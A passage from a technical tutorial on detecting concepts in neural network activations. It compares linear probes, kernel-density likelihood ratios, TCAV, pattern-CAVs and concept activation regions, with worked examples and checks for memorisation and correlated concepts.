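|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% | 68.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% |
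| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 63.7% | 66.7% |

Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that the best-performing combination on all four tests included the kernel method. Half of the combinations they tried included it, counting those that mix it with linear regression. Its advantage over linear regression ranged from −0.4 to 3.4 percentage points with one layer and from −0.3 to 2.3 with all layers. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, results varied by several points between random splits of the data, and HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test queries.

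Combining layers raised linear regression's scores by 0.9 to 5.4 points on the first three tests, often a larger gain than came from using a curved boundary. The methods differed most on the general HaluEval test, which applies directions learned from question answering to other text. Logistic regression on its best layer missed most hallucinations there and had an F1 score of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the kernel method and 0.62 for linear regression. Linear regression also has a flat boundary, so the weakness was specific to the logistic regression probe rather than common to flat boundaries.

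#### Gaussian and kernel classifiers in 2026

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with classifiers closer to density estimation. They gave language models questions with correct or incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and tried to tell from the last token's activation whether the answer was correct.

The researchers first reduced the activations with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the labels. Detection was best with 2 to 8 dimensions in all 11 models and got worse with more. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Reducing the activations with labels can thus help KDE detect a concept. PCA might need many more dimensions to keep the same information.

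Within the reduced space, though, more flexible methods offered little advantage. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, a kernel classifier and the distance to each group's mean all came within 0.02 AUROC of the linear probe across nine models. Splitting each group into two or three clusters lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024. Correct and incorrect answers each seem to form a single cluster, and the two clusters differ mainly in their means, so a linear probe can separate them as well as a more flexible method can.

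On Qwen2-7B, the distance to the two means scored within half a point of logistic regression with up to 100 labels, and 1.2 to 1.5 points higher with 200 or more. Ng and Jordan's result suggests that logistic regression should instead gain ground as labels are added, but 400 labels may be too few to show this, and logistic regression's penalty was fixed in advance.

All these concepts come from language models. Correctness may well have a simpler geometry than "striped", which covers zebras, shirts and road markings, so curved boundaries could do better in a test on photographs.

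### Inputs far from the training data

A linear probe's log odds change at a constant rate along any line that crosses its boundary, so its confidence grows without limit as an activation moves away from the data. Fitting LDA to the eight one-dimensional examples gives a weight of 5.7 per unit and a boundary at 1.71. The jacket, at 1.8, gets a ratio of 1.7, and the X-ray, at 8, gets about $5 \times 10^{15}$. The ratio of the kernel densities was about as extreme, so the densities add only the option to abstain here.

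Linear probes fail on new data often enough that a warning would be useful, and their output doesn't provide one. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other collections of questions, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a further collection it was 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank the answers backwards. New probes trained on that collection reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. A density fitted to the TruthfulQA activations might have flagged the new texts as unfamiliar, but Cho and colleagues did not test this, and results on anomaly detection are mixed. EleutherAI found that high accuracy on some datasets depended on settings that may be difficult to tune.

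The probe needs less computation. Scoring an activation with 512 numbers takes 512 multiplications, whereas a kernel density on the full layer would compare it with each of 400 stored examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes outperformed small prompted and fine-tuned language models while using a fraction of the computation, but at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught too few cases to work as monitors on their own.

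An analyst can combine the two approaches by using a probe to decide between striped and plain, and a single density fitted to all the training photographs to decide whether the input is similar enough to them to classify. A Gaussian with shrinkage on a few components is a reasonable choice for that density. LDA can do both jobs with one model, because its means and covariance also give the Mahalanobis distance to each group. The X-ray, for example, lies 9.5 standard deviations from the striped mean.

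### A rule for choosing

An analyst should start with a regularised logistic probe and the difference of means, using every available negative example if there are fewer than about ten positive ones. If the detector will be used on unfamiliar inputs, it is worth adding a density model so that the detector can abstain on them, whichever method makes the decision.

The two-density method should replace the linear probe only if it does better on held-out photographs. It is most likely to do so when the positives come in distinct kinds, a few hundred examples of each group are available, and reducing the activations to a few labelled directions preserves the concept. A quadratic probe is worth trying too, since it may capture the same curved boundary with less data.

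The comparison should use the photographs on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose they disagree on ten of the 100 photographs in the final test set. If the detectors were equally good, the density-based one would be right on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time, and on at least nine about 1% of the time. A lead of six to four would be too weak to justify replacing the linear probe, which is simpler.

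## How the method compares with concept activation vectors and regions

A linear probe's weight vector is also a direction in activation space, and many explanation methods use such directions to study what affects a network's output. The best known of these methods, TCAV, is more a complement to likelihood scoring than an alternative. Concept activation regions are more similar to likelihood scoring, because their definition contains the same two kernel sums as the likelihood ratio.

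### How TCAV works

TCAV starts with a concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$. To obtain the CAV for stripes, for example, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate photographs of striped objects from random photographs. The analyst then scales the classifier's weight vector, which points towards the striped side, to length 1. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 30 photographs per concept were sometimes enough.

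The next step measures how a class score changes when the activation moves a little way along $v$. If $g_k$ is the score that the later layers give to class $k$, the directional derivative for input $x$ is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-g_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot v.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the concept activation vector $v$ for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and the zebra score has gradients of (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, −1) at three zebra photographs. The derivatives along $v$ are then 2.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for the first two photographs and lowers it for the third.

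The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs that have a positive derivative:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs in class $k$. Here it is 2/3. Only the sign counts, so derivatives of 2.2 and 0.2 contribute equally.

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce a vector, so a high score can be meaningless. The analyst therefore trains the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. Scores from random sets would average 0.5, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the concept failed the test.

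Passing the test is weaker evidence than 500 runs might suggest. In the last hidden layer of many classifiers, each class score is a linear function of the activation, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and each run scores exactly 0 or 1. An average of 0.56 over 500 such runs would be statistically significant, even though 44% of the vectors gave the opposite result. The runs also share the same striped photographs, so adding runs cannot reveal a bias in that set.

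### Presence and sensitivity

A likelihood ratio measures whether a concept is present in one input, while TCAV measures whether a class score responds to the concept, so one can be high when the other is low. A photograph of a plain horse should have a low likelihood ratio for stripes, but the derivative of its "zebra" score in the direction of the stripes concept may be strongly positive, because adding stripes would make the horse look more like a zebra. In a network that classifies furniture, a striped deckchair may have a high ratio even though stripes have almost no effect on any class score.

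A TCAV score does not measure how large a concept's effect is. If stripes slightly raise the "sofa" score for every sofa, the TCAV score is 1, the same as if they raised it a great deal. To find out how much stripes matter, an analyst also needs to look at the size of the derivatives.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. The researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, so a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture.

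The TCAV scores closely matched this evidence. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, both the score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who instead saw saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time. A density detector could not have shown which one a network used either, because a layer may carry information about both regardless of which one the network uses.

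The same paper shows how sensitivity can help explain mistakes. It applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score for the "mild" grade. This fits the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. Likelihood scores could show that a layer detects these aneurysms, but not that the aneurysms affect the grade.

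### Directions that detect and directions that encode

TCAV assumes that moving an activation along $v$ adds stripes and changes nothing else. A classifier's weight vector need not have this property, because the classifier is trained to separate the two groups.

In the earlier example with two neurons, adding stripes to a photograph raises neuron A and leaves neuron B unchanged, so the activation moves along (1, 0). The best linear detector has weights of 2.78 and −2.22, which point about 39 degrees away from that direction.

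Now suppose the network has a "night scene" class whose score falls as B rises and does not depend on A. The gradient of this score is (0, −1) for every photograph. The derivative along the detector's weights is 2.22, or 0.62 after scaling them to length 1, so the TCAV score is 1. An analyst would conclude that stripes make the network more likely to report a night scene, although stripes have no effect on that class's score. The derivative along (1, 0) is correctly zero.

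Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a different vector to avoid this problem. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. They instead predict each neuron's activation from the label $t$, which gives the pattern-CAV

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} \;\propto\; \mu_1-\mu_0.$$

With only two label values, the pattern-CAV is the difference between the group means, which is (1, 0) in the example. It needs no tuning and handles changes of scale correctly. If an analyst multiplies a neuron's outputs by 10, stripes change its output by 10 times as much, and the neuron's entry in the pattern-CAV also grows tenfold. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the neuron's weight instead shrinks to a tenth.

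Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on images to which they could add a concept. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the parts of computer-generated birds. They found the true direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the concept. Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a linear classifier) in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier's weights separated images with the concept from images without it better than pattern-CAVs did.

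The comparison favours pattern-CAVs to some extent, because the average change between paired images is itself a difference of means. It is still appropriate for TCAV, which requires the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. The loss in detection varies between tasks. In the two-neuron example, the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.76, but in *AXBENCH* the difference of means detected concepts as well as a logistic probe.

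Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe the same distinction for many concepts at once. They assume that an activation is a sum of encoding directions $s_j$, each multiplied by the degree $\alpha_j$ to which concept $j$ is present, plus noise. A decoding direction $w_i$ recovers the degree of one concept through an inner product. Without noise,

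$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad w_i\cdot a = \alpha_i \quad\text{if}\quad w_i\cdot s_i = 1 \ \text{ and }\ w_i\cdot s_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j\neq i.$$

A decoding direction must be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other concepts. It can point the same way as its own concept's encoding direction only if that encoding direction is also perpendicular to the others. If stripes have the encoding direction (1, 0) and brightness has (1, 1), the decoding direction for stripes is (1, −1). The detector's weights of 2.78 and −2.22 are close to this direction.

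Doumanoglou and colleagues treat ordinary CAVs as approximate decoding directions and pattern-CAVs as estimates of encoding directions. They recommend using decoding directions to identify what an activation contains, and encoding directions to measure a concept's influence on predictions. Likelihood scoring only identifies what an activation contains, so a density model that detects stripes well does not show how to add stripes to an activation.

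### Concept activation regions

An ordinary CAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two groups. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the network wasn't trained on the concept labels. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras on one diagonal and lions and cows on the other, a flat boundary can cut off any single class. But it can't separate the striped animals from the plain ones, and gets at most three of the four classes right. As in the earlier example with fabrics and animals, extra dimensions can remove the problem.

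Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region of activation space instead of a direction. They begin with a quantity they call the concept density:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a, a_i^{-}),$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations of the $N$ positive and $N$ negative examples, and the kernel $\kappa$ is larger for activations that are closer together. Despite its name, $\rho$ can be negative, so it is not a probability density. The region where it is positive is a natural choice for the concept activation region (CAR).

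With a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, each average is a kernel density estimate without its normalising factor. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\rho(a) = (2\pi)^{d/2}h^{d}\,(L_1 - L_0).$$

The factor in front is always positive, so $\rho$ is positive exactly when $L_1/L_0$ is greater than 1. The region therefore contains exactly the inputs that the likelihood method would label as striped when the priors are equal and both kinds of error count equally. This holds only if both groups use the same kernel. If the striped group had a wider kernel than the plain group, the two normalising factors would differ and the boundaries would no longer coincide.

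The difference and the ratio still measure different things away from the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, $L_1 - L_0$ is about 0.07 for the corduroy jacket, 0.23 for the zebra crossing and practically zero for the X-ray, whose likelihood ratio was $6 \times 10^{14}$. Using the difference therefore prevents extreme confidence far from the data. But as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out, a value near zero can mean either that the two densities are almost equal or that both are tiny. Telling an ambiguous photograph from an unfamiliar one still requires both likelihoods.

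#### From the concept density to a classifier

Evaluating $\rho$ takes one kernel calculation per example, so the cost grows in proportion to the size of the concept sets. For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace it with a support vector classifier. It also adds up kernels centred on examples, but it fits their weights to the labels and gives many examples a weight of zero:

$$\text{striped if}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i^{+}\kappa(a,a_i^{+}) - \sum_i \alpha_i^{-}\kappa(a,a_i^{-}) + \beta > 0.$$

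The classifier scores an input using only the examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors. With 200 photographs in each group, this saves a negligible amount of computation, and the classifier does not estimate the two densities. Far from all the examples, every kernel is close to zero, so the score is close to the constant $\beta$. An X-ray then gets whichever label matches the sign of $\beta$, with no warning that it is unfamiliar.

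Crabbé and van der Schaar went back to the concept density for another task, finding the pixels that matter for recognising a concept. This requires gradients, and the classifier's yes-or-no output has no useful ones. They first tried a density built from the support vectors alone, but the importance scores often vanished because the new activation was too far from any support vector. Using all the examples solved this, and they limited each set to 250 examples to keep the computation manageable.

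#### Invariance under isometries

An isometry is a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation or a shift. If one applies an isometry to a layer's activations and has the next layer undo it, the network's outputs don't change. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their explanations don't change either, provided that the kernel depends only on distance. A Gaussian kernel with a single bandwidth meets this condition, so the likelihood ratio also stays the same.

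This is a limited advantage over linear methods. A logistic probe with a penalty on the squared length of its weights also gives the same predictions after a rotation or shift, because its weights rotate with the data. The result does not cover changes of scale, which can alter kernel scores even when the next layer undoes them.

### How accurate are regions?

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared CAR and CAV classifiers on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. They trained each classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples of a concept and tested it on 100 others. The CAR classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in deeper layers. In the last hidden layer, they averaged 93% accuracy across 112 visual attributes of birds, such as wing colour. On digits, using more than about 200 examples per group brought no further improvement.

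They attribute this to the earlier layers having more dimensions, which gives flat boundaries more room to separate examples. Their choice of concepts may also have helped. Each concept, such as whether a digit contains a loop, follows unambiguously from the class, so it is a collection of classes that the network has learned to separate. A curved boundary can then enclose the clusters for 0, 6, 8 and 9 even if the network has no separate representation of loops. The advantage may be smaller for a concept such as stripes on deckchairs, which does not follow from the class.

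Flat boundaries also did well in one of the paper's own tests. For a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a classifier with a linear kernel, which makes the boundary flat. The classifier detected each of five tumour grades with 90–100% accuracy.

They also define TCAR, a counterpart to the TCAV score, as the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie in the concept's region. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the true share of a class's inputs that have the concept.

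| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But they compare both scores with the true presence of a concept, which favours TCAR because it measures presence, while TCAV measures sensitivity. If a network used beaks but not black wings to recognise crows, a correct sensitivity score for black wings would not match the share of crows that have them. The table supports TCAR as a measure of how often a concept occurs in a class, but it does not show which score better describes what the network uses.

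### Vectors and regions on a scene classifier

A later comparison found almost no difference between flat and curved boundaries. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* studies a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The researchers used three methods to propose concepts for a layer of 64 neurons. Concept induction uses logical reasoning over about two million Wikipedia categories to find what the images that activate a neuron have in common. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons to common English words. The third method asks the language model GPT-4 to propose concepts.

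The flat (CAV) and curved (CAR) classifiers are support vector machines trained on 80% of the images from a web search. The table shows their average accuracy on the remaining 20%.

| Source of concepts | Number of concepts | CAV | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |

The curved boundary was more accurate for "building" (94.0% against 86.9%), while the flat one was more accurate for "flusher" (92.9% against 82.9%). Each difference amounts to only six or seven test images, so these results are not good evidence that "building" needs a curved boundary and "flusher" does not.

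The choice of concepts may explain why these results differ from those of Crabbé and van der Schaar. All three methods propose concepts to describe what activates a single neuron. If a neuron responds to skyscrapers, its axis is already a useful direction for a linear classifier. A fair test would choose a concept such as stripes without regard to how any neuron behaves.

### Error margins for single neurons

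The same project also measured how reliably a single neuron's activation indicates a concept. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, note that a neuron labelled "sky" should be active when an image shows sky and inactive when it shows only other things. They give each label an error margin, which indicates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to show the concept. They validated the margins with responses from human participants.

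The activation rates in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* show why such margins are necessary. The first two columns of numbers below come from held-out test images. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, and the last column applies Bayes' rule with an assumed base rate of 5%.

| Label of the neuron | Active for images of the concept | Active for other images | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the concept if active |
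|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 80.7% | 15.1% | 5.3 | 22% |
| Crosswalk | 91.5% | 28.9% | 3.2 | 14% |
| Skyscraper | 100% | 71.8% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Central reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% | 1.1 | 6% |

The neuron for central reservations (the strips that divide the two sides of a main road) is active for nearly all images of them, but also for most other images, so knowing that it is active barely changes the probability that an image shows one. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since a photograph from a search for "road" can easily show a central reservation.

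Counting a neuron only as active or inactive also discards how active it is. The average activation of the same neuron was 7.43 for images of central reservations and 3.71 for other images. One-dimensional densities for this neuron would use that difference. Densities over several neurons could use more information, and Dalal and colleagues likewise expect the network to spread information over groups of neurons.

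### A direction that changes with the input

A CAV is the same for every input, whereas kernel densities can give each activation its own direction, the one in which the log likelihood ratio rises fastest. The formula below follows from the definition of the density estimate, but it has not been tested as a method for explaining networks.

Suppose both groups have Gaussian bumps of width $h$. For group $c$, give each example $a_i$ a weight that depends on its distance from the new activation $a$, and calculate the weighted mean:

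$$m_c(a) = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2/2h^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert a-a_j\rVert^2/2h^2\right)},$$

where both sums run over the examples in that group. Nearby examples dominate this mean. Differentiating the log of the kernel density gives

$$\nabla \log L_c(a) = \frac{m_c(a)-a}{h^2},$$

so the density rises fastest in the direction of the local mean. Subtracting the result for the plain group from the result for the striped group removes $a$:

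$$\nabla\log\frac{L_1(a)}{L_0(a)} = \frac{m_1(a)-m_0(a)}{h^2}.$$

The direction therefore points from the local mean of the plain examples towards the local mean of the striped ones. For the jacket at 1.8, with a bandwidth of 0.5, the local means are 2.19 for the striped examples and 1.44 for the plain ones. The gradient of the log ratio is their difference divided by the squared bandwidth, 0.75/0.25 = 3.0, so moving the activation to 1.9 should raise the log ratio by about 0.3. The ratio rises from 1.29 to 1.74, which increases its logarithm by 0.30.

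The formula is more useful where no single direction describes the concept. In the earlier example with striped fabrics around −3, plain photographs around 0 and striped animals around 3, the striped and plain images have the same mean, so the pattern-CAV is zero. With the exact densities, the gradient of the log ratio is about −3 at an activation of −1.5, pointing towards the fabrics, and about 3 at 1.5, pointing towards the animals.

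#### How the bandwidth and coordinates affect it

The direction has the same two limits as the likelihood ratio. It approaches the pattern-CAV's direction when $h$ is very large, and points from the nearest plain example to the nearest striped one when $h$ is very small.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses differences between individual examples. It finds pairs of positive and negative examples along the boundary between two concepts, calculates the direction from the negative to the positive example in each pair, and fits one fixed vector to all these directions. In a small digit classifier, this vector usually raised the score of the target digit more than a CAV did. Combining many pairs should average out much of the noise, whereas a local direction based on two or three photographs would also contain their differences in lighting and scenery.

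An analyst can take a local direction that detects the concept or one that encodes it. With a full bandwidth matrix $H$, the gradient is $H^{-1}(m_1-m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the local means. The gradient is a local version of the detector's weights, and $m_1-m_0$ is a local version of the pattern-CAV. An analyst who wants to adapt TCAV should therefore move activations along $m_1-m_0$ rather than along the gradient. The two directions coincide when the bumps are round in the original activation space, but usually differ after whitening. In the two-neuron example, if $H$ is proportional to the within-group covariance and $m_1-m_0$ is (1, 0), the gradient is proportional to (2.78, −2.22).

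#### The local vector in the CAR paper

Crabbé and van der Schaar define a similar local CAV, but use the gradient of the concept density $\rho$ instead of the log ratio. They multiply it by the gradient of a class score to measure sensitivity, as TCAV does with its fixed vector. In terms of the local means, their vector is proportional to

$$L_1(a)\,(m_1(a)-a) - L_0(a)\,(m_0(a)-a).$$

On the boundary, where $L_1 = L_0$, the gradient of the difference $L_1-L_0$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the log ratio. Elsewhere the two can point in opposite directions. For example, the zebra crossing's activation, 3.6, lies beyond all four striped examples. There the log ratio rises by about 5.7 per unit increase in activation, because the activation moves further from the plain examples, but the difference falls by about 0.54 per unit, because the activation also moves away from the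 striped ones.

Following the log ratio could therefore push an activation into regions where the network has never operated and its class scores may mean little. The gradient of $\rho$ points back towards real examples but becomes very small far from the data. Neither gives a reliable direction for an input like the X-ray, so an analyst should apply the rule for abstaining before calculating either one.

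### The methods side by side

All the methods in the table need labelled examples of the concept and access to a hidden layer. The third column lists what else they need.

| Method | Question | Further inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Is this activation more typical of inputs with the concept or without it? | A bandwidth; a base rate if the analyst wants a probability | Two likelihoods and their ratio |
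| Linear probe | On which side of a flat boundary does this activation lie? | A penalty strength | A probability for each input |
| TCAV | Does a small step towards the concept raise a class score? | Inputs from the class; gradients of the later layers | The share of the class's inputs with a positive derivative |
| Pattern-CAV | In which direction do activations move when the concept appears? | None | One vector |
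| CAR | Does this activation lie in the concept's region? | A kernel | Yes or no for each input |
| TCAR | How often does the concept occur in a class, according to the activations? | Inputs from the class; a fitted region | The share of the class's inputs inside the region |
| Neuron label with error margin | If this neuron is active, how likely is the concept? | Images of many other concepts | A probability for each neuron |
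| Gradient of the log ratio (derivation only) | In which direction does the evidence for the concept rise fastest from here? | A bandwidth | A different vector for each input |

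## Checking what a concept score shows

A concept detector can produce convincing scores for the wrong reason. It may have memorised its examples, learned to recognise grassland instead of stripes, or found information that the network never uses. Each failure needs its own check, and the checks that take the least work come first.

### Accuracy at the concept's real frequency

The analyst first measures accuracy on labelled photographs that were not used for fitting or tuning. The usual summary is the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It also does not depend on how common the concept is, which makes it misleading for rare concepts.

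Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity (the share of striped photographs it detects) and 90% specificity (the share of plain photographs it correctly rejects). On a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of its detections are correct. Now suppose that only 1% of inputs are striped. Among 10,000 inputs, the detector finds 90 of the 100 striped ones, but it also reports stripes in 990 of the 9,900 plain ones. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is

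$$\frac{90}{90+990} \approx 8\%.$$

If both groups' scores are Gaussian with equal spread, this detector has a high AUROC of 0.965. But raising the threshold until half of its detections are correct would make it miss about half of the striped inputs.

The analyst should therefore report sensitivity and precision at the frequency the detector will meet in use, which takes many negatives. Even if the detector makes no false alarms on the 50 plain test photographs in the specification, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%, and the precision would then be only 13%. A precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. To establish that rate, the analyst would need about 330 plain photographs without a single false alarm. An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 50 photographs of each kind also has a margin of about 0.06 either way.

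### Random labels

A detector can also do well on new inputs because it has memorised something that recurs in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes that use the activations of the language model ELMo to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The same words occur in the training and test texts, so a probe could identify a word and recall its usual tag.

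To measure this, they gave every word a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained new probes on these control labels. A random tag has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict it only by memorising which tag goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control labels.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control labels | Selectivity |
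|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural-network probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but was far better at memorising. Restricting either probe raised its selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

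A kernel density model stores every example, so with a narrow bandwidth it can reproduce any labelling of the photographs used to fit it. But random labels for single photographs would reveal little about memorisation, because each photograph occurs only once and no detector could predict the random label of a new one. The analyst needs something that recurs, such as the kind of object:

1. Sort the photographs into about 20 kinds, such as deckchairs, shirts, horses and walls.
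2. Give half of the kinds the random label A and the other half B.
3. Fit one density to the A photographs and one to the B photographs, using the same layer, number of components and method of choosing the bandwidth as for stripes.
4. Measure the accuracy on held-out photographs of the same kinds, then repeat with new random labels and average the results.

If the model is 90% accurate for stripes and 88% for the random labels, it can recognise kinds of object almost as well as stripes. The analyst then has to check whether stripes coincide with particular kinds of object in the dataset, for example because every striped animal is a zebra. Using fewer components or a wider bandwidth should reduce accuracy on the random labels.

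Shuffling the labels of single photographs has one use, which is to measure how much trying many settings raises the best accuracy by luck. If an analyst compares 20 useless, independent detectors on 100 validation photographs, the best will typically be about 59% accurate.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because their ideal solution is a lookup table. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore an imperfect measure of a detector's capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautiously interprets low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell whether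 the probe exploited spurious features.

### An untrained network

The analyst can also fit the same detector to a copy of the network with random weights. If it does about as well there, the concept was easy to recover from the input, and training may not have taught the network anything about it. Even random filters respond differently to repeated edges and plain surfaces, so a detector for stripes will probably work to some extent on the random network.

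Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from the trained layer and 96.3% from the untrained network. The accuracies were almost the same, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information, which Hewitt and Liang take to be linguistic properties the network had learned.

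For a density model, the analyst has to recalculate the means, components and bandwidth on the untrained network, because its activations have different scales and correlations. An AUROC of 0.95 on the trained network and 0.93 on the untrained one would mean that stripes can be detected from the activations, but that training contributed little to this. The detector could still be useful for finding striped photographs.

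### Correlated concepts

Suppose half the people in a collection of portraits are men, and a fifth of the men and none of the women have beards. All the positive examples for "beard" are then men, as are 44% of the negatives. A detector that only distinguishes men from women would flag every positive example and 44% of the negatives. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would be 78%, even though it can't detect beards.

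Density models have the same problem. If a layer encodes "male" but not "beard", exact densities give every man a likelihood ratio for "beard" of 1/0.44, or about 2.25, and every woman a ratio of zero. If the layer encodes both, and the two encodings vary independently among people with beards and among people without, their ratios multiply, so a clean-shaven man still gets an unwarranted factor of 2.25 for being male.

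Directions become mixed as well. If the effects of the two concepts on the activation simply add up, the difference between the group means is

$$\mu_1-\mu_0 = v_{\text{beard}} + 0.56\,v_{\text{male}},$$

where 0.56 is the difference between the shares of men in the two groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same warning about pattern-CAVs when an unwanted concept's labels correlate with those of a concept that matters for the task.

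In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurately a probe can detect a concept that is absent from its training data. For each object, such as a horse, they trained one probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe whose only positive examples were 50 photographs without horses that the first probe had misclassified as horses. Across 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes.

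The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap between the two probes comes from the design, since the second probe's positive examples were selected using the first. Even so, 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned "horse" if a probe trained without horses reaches 74%. An analyst can run the same test on a density model by replacing the striped examples with plain photographs that wrongly received high ratios.

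#### Separating the directions

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate correlated concepts by fitting all their directions together. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, in which beards, moustaches and neckties often occur together. For the direction $v_i$ of each of $n$ concepts, they measured

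$$O_i = 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\cos(v_i,v_j)\right|,$$

which is 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if it is parallel to them. Starting from pattern-CAVs, they added a penalty for every pair of directions that is not perpendicular.

Within 300 rounds of training, the directions became almost or completely perpendicular, while the average AUROC changed little. In a test of different penalty strengths, moderate penalties slightly raised the AUROC and very strong ones sharply reduced it. The effect also varied between concepts. In one network, the AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

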